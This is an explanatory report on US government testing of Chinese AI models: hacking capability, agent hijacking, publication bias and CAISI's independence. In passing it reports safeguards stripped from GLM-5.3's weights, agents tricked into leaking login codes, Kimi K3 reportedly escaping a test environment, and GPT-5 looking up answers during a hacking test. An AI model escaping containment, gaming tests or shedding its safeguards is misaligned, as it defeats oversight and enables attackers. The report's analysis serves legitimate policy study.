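Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, publicly citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said he knew of no other Chinese laboratory that had done so. During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled settings. It also planned to restrict the most sensitive functions to verified users.

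However, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The delay doesn't seem to have made the safeguards strong, given what Anthropic and Irregular found afterwards. Its main value was probably the head start it gave defenders, which was short compared with the one Anthropic provided by limiting Mythos Preview to trusted organisations. Those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

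GLM models have helped defenders too. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model.

The best-known example of defensive use is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face first tried leading American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, and it then used GLM-5.2. An investigator and an attacker may need to ask a model about the same malicious code, so a filter that can't tell them apart will sometimes block the investigator.

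Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had its own reasons to publicise the story. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI, which rates how AI companies handle risk, calls this overstated. He says attackers move faster. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

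The case shows that safeguards can hurt defenders in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for releasing the most capable models openly, because Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which was far worse than GLM-5.3 at building attacks. American developers could also fix much of the problem by vetting security teams before they need help. OpenAI and Anthropic both give registered organisations access to their strongest hacking models.

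### Have attacks increased?

No benchmark can confirm Brockman's prediction that models like GLM-5.3 would help attackers in the real world. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which the team used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already published fixes for the flaws but had not yet delivered them to users. The experiment makes the threat more concrete than a score on ExploitBench does, and it gives software companies a good reason to deliver fixes faster.

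Nathan Lambert, the researcher who had questioned the idea of a single gap between open and closed models, doubted that disaster would follow. In early October he wrote that little seemed to have changed in the month since Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. He even thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open in April, when Anthropic warned that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe".

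A few weeks later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert discussed a wave of serious software flaws that people had begun to call "Black October" and the suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. He largely kept to his view but was now "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a costly and turbulent period. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

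None of this evidence links the October incidents to GLM-5.3. A rise in reported flaws can be a good sign if defenders are finding them before attackers do. Axios reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government in August, but that was before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

The lack of a proven link is only weak reassurance, because Z.ai has no record when someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private server, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

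## What have governments and businesses done with the findings?

Governments began banning DeepSeek's app months before CAISI published a test of any Chinese model, mostly because the app sends user data to China. Congress and think tanks later cited figures from the evaluations, but none of the bans is clearly based on them. American companies kept adopting Chinese models, including some that CAISI has published nothing about.

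### Device bans and bills

In late January 2025, the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek, and Texas banned the app from state devices. New York and Virginia followed in February. By March, several bureaus of the Commerce Department, which oversees the testing institute, had banned it from staff devices. Abroad, Italy's data protection regulator blocked the app in January, and Australia removed it from government devices in February.

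These decisions didn't need a test of the model, because an official who types a confidential memo into the app sends it to China however well the model resists jailbreaks.

Members of Congress also acted before CAISI did. In February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to ban the DeepSeek app from federal devices. In April, the House Select Committee on China called for a ban on Chinese model purchases by federal agencies and contractors, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. In June, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep AI from China and three other rival countries out of federal agencies, with exceptions for uses such as research.

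| Step | Date | Before CAISI's first evaluation? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device bans by the Navy, several states and Commerce bureaus | January–March 2025 | Yes | No known repeal |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | February 2025 | Yes | Not known to have passed |
| No Adversarial AI Act | June 2025 | Yes | Not known to have passed |
| Order to the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems | December 2025 | No | Law, in the annual defence act |

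The Pentagon ban is the only one of the four that came after the evaluation. In the same month, Republican committee chairmen asked the Pentagon to go further and list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List Deepseek* (2025), the listing would make clear that the department should not contract with the company. Two of those chairmen were still recommending a government-wide ban in November 2026, which suggests that the two bills had made no progress.

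The White House has looked for measures short of a ban. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would cut off American access to their technology without a licence. By July 2026, officials were instead discussing purchasing rules and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

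In November, three people told Reuters that the Trump administration might require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), describes this as a way to "name and shame" companies without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Knowing only that a company uses Alibaba's Qwen would not help customers much, because they would also need to know where the model runs and what it can do with their data.

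### How others cited the evaluations

*Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (Remler, 2026), says that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely" than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The Washington Times (2026) repeated the sentence. Both used the present tense in June 2026, but the figure comes from CAISI's test of R1-0528, a model from May 2025. DeepSeek had since released V4, and CAISI has published no hijacking results for it.

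Remler argued that policymakers should ask what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, because ranking them against American models leads to complacency when the gap is wide and defeatism when it is narrow. The twelvefold figure is itself a comparison with American models, so the finding that R1-0528 agents tried to give away login codes in 37% of attacks would have suited his argument better.

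### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA (which is separate from CAISI) took up the AI companies' complaints about distillation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. It alleged that the companies hid behind resellers and shared subscriptions, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them.

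The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out that awareness does not mean the government directed it, and that the agencies hedged even the claim of awareness. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

The advisory is much more specific than the companies' earlier accusations, but some of its details can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, but DeepSeek had already released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which would make the accusation possible. But they also use the accusation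 to call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, and that figure is for the original V3. When DeepSeek trained that version, only the oldest models on the list, such as GPT-4o, were available.

The advisory is not a response to CAISI's evaluations, which had not covered distillation. It advises American AI developers, not businesses that use Chinese models. The agencies want developers to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers. The Next Web objected to altering answers because a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that distillation is common in legitimate research, which the agencies acknowledge.

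### What the House investigation found at three companies

The fullest account of how American businesses use Chinese models is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff.

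**Airbnb** runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. According to 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026), Airbnb had described its use of Chinese models as very limited and told reporters that the great majority of its AI applications use American models. Both accounts can be true if Airbnb was counting applications rather than exchanges.

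**Anysphere** built Composer 2, the main model it sells under its own name, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model. This is the committees' best evidence that adoption is hard to track, because a Cursor customer could have used a Chinese model every day without knowing it.

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It counted a family if it had spent at least $5,000 running it, which is a low threshold for a company of its size. DoorDash estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

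Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. The committees accepted that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the weights on American servers. The concession is notable because data had been the main reason for the early bans. It also contrasts with the House Select Committee on China's April announcement, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), which included the charge that the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day".

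The concession doesn't cover people who use services hosted in China. According to an article in War on the Rocks, most users of Chinese open-weight models run them on their own machines, but many do not.

### The comparison with Huawei

Garbarino and Moolenaar compared Chinese AI models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect the problem to be worse with AI, since a company can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

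They are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, but DoorDash's answers suggest that in most uses it would be much easier to replace, because there is no hardware to remove. The threat of a supplier raising prices or withdrawing is also weaker because, as IANS explains, a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded. It would lose access to improvements, which matters because models age within months, but its service would not stop. The committees reported that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

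The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models, some from the same families that American companies use. The tenders are evidence that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but they don't show that a copy of Qwen used to summarise Airbnb's support calls is any more dangerous.

A series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 is more relevant to security. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If so, this is an actual case of the misuse that testers had warned about. The reports do not establish how much the model contributed, or whether another open-weight model would have worked as well. A ban on American companies using the model also would not reduce this danger, which comes from its availability to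 criminals.

### How the committees used NIST's finding

In their foreword, the chairmen cite NIST's finding that the newest model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. This was CAISI's September result for GLM-5.3. The chairmen also cite a stronger claim from "an American frontier AI developer" that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview.

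The foreword does not name that developer, Anthropic, so readers can't tell from it that the claim came from a competitor of Z.ai. Bot Mutiny then attributed the finding on building complete attacks to a joint assessment by NIST and a frontier developer, although the foreword presents their findings separately.

The chairmen concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in hacking, a conclusion they could have reached without Anthropic's tests. CAISI's estimate of a lag of about four months supports that conclusion, though Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months.

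The committees also reported that someone had modified downloaded weights of GLM-5.3 to cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. A criminal group or a government could easily afford that.

### What the committees recommended

The report makes twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

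- an American programme to develop open-weight models;
- a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product;
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure;
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

The ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. None of this would stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer support.

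The AI Action Plan already assigns CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, but neither Smalley nor Bot Mutiny names an agency for this recommendation. A bill of materials would make CAISI's results more useful, because a company can't look up the evaluation of a model it doesn't know it is using. The results would still apply only partly to a product like Composer 2, because Anysphere trained the base model further, which can change its abilities and what it refuses to do.

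### Why companies kept adopting Chinese models

The committees said Chinese models are being adopted because they are cheap, companies can adapt them, and no American open-weight model matches them at the same price. CAISI's results support much of this. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its nearest American competitor on most tests, and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

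The freedom to adapt a model matters because many business tasks are narrow and repetitive. A smaller model trained on a company's own past cases may summarise support calls as well as a leading one. An open letter by American companies, published by Microsoft (2026), recommends keeping the most capable models for problems that need them and using cheaper ones elsewhere. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that a model running inside a drone or a car keeps working without a network connection and avoids the delay of contacting a data centre.

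These reasons apply to open-weight models from any country, but companies chose Chinese ones largely because the American selection was weaker. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Chinese models also made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading model-sharing site. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling as American alternatives. But the three models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. The chairmen asked Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products.

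Airbnb took a security precaution by keeping its Chinese models on American servers. Mark Montgomery, of the hawkish think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, was therefore too harsh, at least on Airbnb, when he told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. But Airbnb's precaution only controls where the data goes. An assistant that reads messages from thousands of strangers could still be hijacked, and the possible harm depends on what the assistant has permission to do.

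CAISI's work would have given Airbnb limited help, because none of its published evaluations is about Qwen. The centre has concentrated on the most capable new releases, which suits a search for national security threats, but businesses may find more use for smaller or older models that nobody in government has reported on.

### The proposal for a warning within 72 hours

Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish national security risk assessments of advanced Chinese models within 72 hours of release. That would be a large change from CAISI's practice since 2025. He counted only three government assessments by June 2026 and complained that they had appeared weeks or months after the models, even when the technical work was finished.

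| Model | Time from launch to publication | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | About 6 weeks | Broad |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 days | Capability, slant and adoption |
| GLM-5.2 | 31 days | Capability, hijacking and safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 7 days | Hacking only |
| GLM-5.3 | 34 days | Hacking |

Speed matters because nobody can recall a downloaded model, and a company that has built one into a larger system may need months to remove it, as DoorDash's estimate shows. A warning in the first week could reach engineers while they are still choosing a model. It could also alert network defenders to new hacking abilities before attackers have learned to use them.

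But three days leave little time to discover that a test has gone wrong. Japan's AI Safety Institute at first scored GLM-5.3 far too low because of faulty settings. Under a 72-hour deadline, a government could easily have announced that the most dangerous open-weight model yet was harmless. Testers also need time to check the records of a model's work for signs of cheating, repeat long simulated attacks, and tailor hijacking attempts to the model. People still repeat the twelvefold figure nine months after CAISI published it, which suggests that a mistaken first result would be hard to correct.

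The Kimi K3 assessment is the closest thing to a trial of Remler's idea. CAISI and UK AISI finished it in a week by testing only hacking and calling the result preliminary. Moonshot also helped by opening its hosted service before the weights were due to be released. A three-day report would probably have to be narrower still, perhaps a fixed set of automated tests with a fuller evaluation to follow.

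CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days after completing it, so it could have warned users that much earlier without cutting any tests.

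## Did testing Chinese models serve safety or commercial rivalry?

CAISI's work on Chinese models could serve three purposes: protecting users and the public, helping American companies against cheaper rivals, or helping the American government compete with China. A single report can serve all three. For example, a warning that DeepSeek's agents are easy to hijack protects a company that was about to use one, and it also helps OpenAI win that company as a customer. But a testing centre focused mainly on safety would choose different models, tests and wording from one focused mainly on helping American companies or competing with China.

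### What each purpose predicts

| | Protecting users and the public | Helping American companies | Competing with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | The most dangerous and most widely used, from any country | Chinese models that win the most customers | The most capable Chinese models |
| What is measured | Misuse, hijacking, loss of human control | Price, quality, popularity, faults that put buyers off | The gap with American models, hacking ability, propaganda |
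| What is published | Good and bad results for every country, unless they would help attackers | Faults in Chinese models, little about American ones | Evidence of an American lead, with the most sensitive findings kept secret |
| How it is presented | Specific warnings with their limits | A reason to buy American | A national victory or a national threat |

CAISI's choice of models fits competition with China best. It has published six reports on Chinese models, and most cover what was then the most capable Chinese or open-weight model. None covers Alibaba's widely used Qwen models. A centre trying to win customers for American companies, or to protect as many users as possible, would have picked Qwen early. Officials who want to know how close China has come would pick the strongest model, as CAISI usually did. So would a centre worried about cyberattacks, because the strongest downloadable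 model is the most useful to an attacker.

CAISI's treatment of American open-weight models is clearer evidence of its motives. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI needs no agreement with the developer and has no unreleased product to keep secret. If its only aim were to protect the public, it should have published reports on some of them too. NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes none, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation. CAISI has used OpenAI's gpt-oss only as a reference model. By 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were more capable than the American ones, which is a good reason to test them first but not to test only them.

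CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation looked partly commercial because it included prices and download counts. CAISI then stopped reporting downloads and reported on cost only once more, when the result favoured DeepSeek. It also stopped publishing results on political slant, which is hard to explain as competition between states, since propaganda was the only subject on which the AI Action Plan had mentioned publication.

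Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained to Lutnick that this left a "critical gap" in the government's knowledge of Chinese AI. He asked whether CAISI would test future models for Chinese Communist Party talking points. He also cited reports from outside researchers that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August 2026 and reached the open internet. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, Moonshot and GLM-5.2 include no test of whether a model tries to get around its operator's controls, which one would expect a centre devoted to safety to check.

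CAISI's 2026 publications are the clearest evidence against the commercial explanation. The agency reported DeepSeek V4 Pro's low costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks, which a company selling a rival model would hardly have wanted a government agency to do.

### What Lutnick said and what the testers wrote

In January 2025, before CAISI tested DeepSeek, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, accused the company of stealing American technology, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In March he wanted American industry to lead security audits of companies like DeepSeek, according to Benzinga's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Sounds Alarm On AI Threats*. This would have put DeepSeek's competitors in charge of checking it, whereas government staff carried out CAISI's evaluation.

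His public statements about the results were much bolder than the technical documents.

| Subject | Lutnick | NIST and its testers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's ability, 2025 | "American AI dominates" | Including a model does not "assert their superiority over any other model" |
| DeepSeek's danger, 2025 | Relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" | Faults in security and censorship "may pose a risk" |
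| Kimi K3, 2026 | It "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" | It is "significantly below" the leaders on preliminary hacking tests |

The disclaimer about superiority comes from the DeepSeek report. MeriTalk quoted it along with CAISI's warning that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

Lutnick went beyond the DeepSeek evidence in two ways. He drew a conclusion about "foreign AI", which includes French and Canadian models, from tests of one Chinese company's models. He also treated DeepSeek's poor performance as evidence of danger, though the hijacking results would have supported that claim much better. His post on X was more accurate about performance, saying that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering", where CAISI had found the largest gaps. But Tom's Hardware reported that the post also warned against letting "our adversaries"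 control AI.

In July 2026, Lutnick posted that CAISI's latest report showed Kimi K3 behind the leading American models, and credited this to America's innovators and technologists. Kimi K3 did trail in hacking, but UK AISI and CAISI had tested nothing else, and they described their results as preliminary evaluations "on a small set" of benchmarks. Lutnick's two sentences mention neither this limit nor the findings most useful to network defenders: Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and it had once completed a whole simulated attack on its own.

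NIST contributed to the triumphant tone in 2025 by printing Lutnick's statement in its announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation, under a headline about "shortcomings and risks". Its 2026 pages on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 have neutral titles and no statement from him. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI called the model's record on safeguards and security "mixed" and printed Z.ai's claims next to its own results.

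The presentation is good evidence that Lutnick used the tests to promote American AI. It is much weaker evidence that the people who ran the tests shared that aim, since their reports became more restrained while his posts did not.

### Why are most results on American models unpublished?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only a handful of them. All its known reports on individual models since Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025 have been about Chinese models.

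There are some exceptions to the silence on American models:

- In late 2024, before the renaming, the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST published its hijacking attacks on Claude in January 2025.
- CAISI prints American scores in its reports on Chinese models for comparison.
- NIST disclosed the cases in which GPT-5 had looked up answers during a hacking test.
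- UK AISI publishes results on American models in their own right.

The American government has therefore published two full reports on named American models, both under President Biden and both with British help.

UK AISI has been more even-handed. It has published results from the same kinds of test for American models and for China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. On its hardest short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes on a task that might take a human expert 12 hours. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, but it failed, like every other model, in a simulation of an industrial control system.

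Some of the reasons for treating American models differently are sound. CAISI often sees them before release, sometimes without their usual safeguards, and a developer would stop sharing them if rivals could read about its unfinished products. Publishing an unfixed weakness would also help attackers. These reasons justify delaying publication, but they are much weaker once the developer has released the model and fixed the fault.

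In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, were reportedly worried that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

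Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to build a classified testing process. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers, according to a letter in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

But the reports NIST published after that instruction covered Chinese models: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It is unclear whether officials exempted Chinese models from the pause or relaxed it.

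The worry about misuse doesn't explain this pattern well. Reading Mythos's test scores doesn't give anyone access to it, but a report that GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks points criminals to a model they can download. Mythos's abilities weren't secret either, since CAISI published Mythos Preview's hacking scores in the GLM-5.2 report that July, where they showed how far ahead America was. The pattern makes more sense if officials wanted to control what the public learned about American models but were happy to publicise that Chinese models lagged behind.

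CAISI's publication could also have become lopsided even if everyone at the centre cared only about safety. CAISI tests unreleased American models only with their developers' permission, so it has a reason not to embarrass them, while it has no agreement with DeepSeek or Z.ai to lose. However, UK AISI also depends on the goodwill of American companies and still publishes, so this dependence doesn't necessarily prevent publication.

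### How independent is CAISI?

CAISI's official duties can conflict. The centre tests models, but it is also industry's point of contact in the government and has to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. NIST's list of the centre's duties also includes helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. If CAISI published evidence that an American model was dangerous, a foreign regulator could use it to justify the rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose, whereas a bad result for a Chinese model would not create this problem.

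The testing agreements of May 2026 are hard to judge from outside. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes them as part of a sharp change by an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation to beat China. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose the agreements' details. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department also removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

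The agreements give American companies a private warning that they can act on before release, while Chinese companies get a public report. This is partly because the Chinese companies chose to release their models without showing them to CAISI first, although it is far from clear that CAISI would have offered them the same terms.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then replaced him within days. Transformer writes that the White House intervened four days into his tenure, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. But The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the department thanked Burns and said it had decided to move in a different direction while he was still joining the centre.

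The department did not cite one reasonable argument against appointing him, which was that a director who had recently worked for Anthropic would have been responsible for testing its competitors, including Chinese ones. Critics could have called every bad result for DeepSeek a favour to his old employer.

If the reported reason is right, the removal is strong evidence against the idea that CAISI worked for Anthropic, though it doesn't rule out favours to other American companies. Competition with China doesn't explain the removal well either, since losing a respected expert made CAISI worse at assessing Chinese models. The removal best supports the conclusion that the White House's domestic quarrels could override whatever purpose the centre had.

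His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

The administration's treatment of Anthropic is also hard to explain if its aim was simply to help American companies. Early in 2026, it declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". No Chinese AI company had faced an equivalent sanction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.

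In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House claimed Anthropic had given Mythos access to an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. If the claim is true, rivalry with China hurt an American company. One source blamed Anthropic's poor relations with the administration.

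CAISI had little to do with the outcome. It seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer describes a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders in which the tests had little influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

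By autumn, the White House was taking a more direct role in the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that three senior officials would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre.

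Both choices are awkward. Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing. Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude in the same month that CAISI published its assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The assessment doesn't mention copying, and nothing in it suggests that Kratsios influenced it. But a developer could reasonably doubt a tester whose supervisor has already accused that developer of wrongdoing.

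Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others in the same report thought closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. That may be true, but the centre would have to give up some independence.

### The best case for each side

Hartford made the clearest case that the testing served commercial rivalry. He argued that if the Chinese government had published a report attacking Meta's Llama because people could jailbreak it, Americans would have called that protectionism. He did not object in principle to a government promoting its own industry, but he wanted the government to "call it what it is" rather than present it as security research.

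His thought experiment is a fair test of how the reports are presented and which countries' models they cover, but it doesn't discredit every result. If Chinese testers had shown that agents built on Llama gave away login codes as often as DeepSeek's did, American companies would have had good reason to care, whatever Beijing's motives were. Hartford also wanted CAISI to test older American models, such as GPT-3 from 2020. This would have shown how American safeguards had improved but been little use to a business choosing a model in 2025.

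Chinese officials have mostly answered accusations about copying and military ties, not CAISI's measurements.

- In June 2025, a Defence Ministry spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, dismissed an American official's claim that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military as "slander and smear", as reported by Jiang (2025), in *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*.
- In July 2026, the Commerce Ministry told Washington to stop "smearing and sanction threats", and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms*.
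- In September, Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, rejected the joint advisory on distillation and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports.

The Commerce Ministry made the best of these arguments, which is that if companies in both countries distil models, it is unfair to threaten only the Chinese ones with sanctions. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, the ministry also flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. The charge of unequal treatment could hold even if that denial were false, but it needs examples of American companies breaking a Chinese developer's terms, because distilling a model is different when its licence allows it.

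None of these replies gives a reason to doubt CAISI's hijacking or hacking scores. Z.ai even supported the American concern about hacking when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, defended CAISI's public reports as helping researchers, developers and businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". He also praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. He thus defended the reports on grounds of both safety and national competition, and evidently saw no conflict between the two. He wanted CAISI to publish, as far as possible, its research on advanced models in general, not just Chinese ones.

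In his 2025 testimony, Fist gave a better reason to pay special attention to Chinese models. People had used DeepSeek more than 800 million times that March, about a sixth of ChatGPT's total, and China was now distributing models close to the best "globally, fast, and for free". A fault could therefore spread widely before anyone in the American government had looked at the model. This justifies testing Chinese models promptly, but not keeping quiet about equivalent faults in American ones.

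MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praising CAISI at its launch for covering the risks of "both domestic and foreign models". CAISI's mandate does cover both, and it tests both, but readers outside the government can mostly see only its work on foreign models.

### A company's motive and the truth of its claim

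OpenAI and Anthropic both stood to gain when the government criticised DeepSeek, which is a reason to check their claims. Government tests broadly support Anthropic's warnings about DeepSeek's safeguards and GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but OpenAI offered no evidence that DeepSeek was "state-controlled". The companies had similar commercial motives in all these cases, so readers can't judge from motive which claims were right.

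Critics such as Hartford also have interests at stake. He discloses that he makes uncensored models, and he would be worse off if customers or officials came to see weak safeguards as a danger. He was still right that NIST's headline comparison was between an open model and closed ones.

Motive matters more for judging what information is missing. If testers find five serious faults in an American model and five in a Chinese one, then publish only the Chinese five, readers will wrongly conclude that the American model is safer, even though a check of the published results would find no mistake. The remedy is to publish comparable results for both. CAISI's unequal publication is a more serious problem than Lutnick's boasts because readers can check the boasts against the report, but can't compare the report with one they have never seen.

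The American reference scores reduce this problem but don't remove it, because CAISI chooses the tests for a report on a Chinese model and can leave out subjects on which only an American model performed poorly.

### What critics and supporters want to change

The most direct reform would be to apply the same tests and publication rules to models from every country. Hartford's complaints about missing comparisons and secret benchmarks imply much of this reform. CAISI has since released more of its own tests, including its hacking exercises and mathematics problems, but it keeps others private. It could publish each set of questions when it replaces that set, so that outsiders could check past results.

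Under a common rule, CAISI could publish its findings on any open-weight model at once and wait until release for a closed one, with extra time for the developer to fix a serious fault. CAISI would then have published reports on gpt-oss and GPT-5 as well as on DeepSeek. But the rule might make American companies less willing to share their models, unless Congress made testing compulsory.

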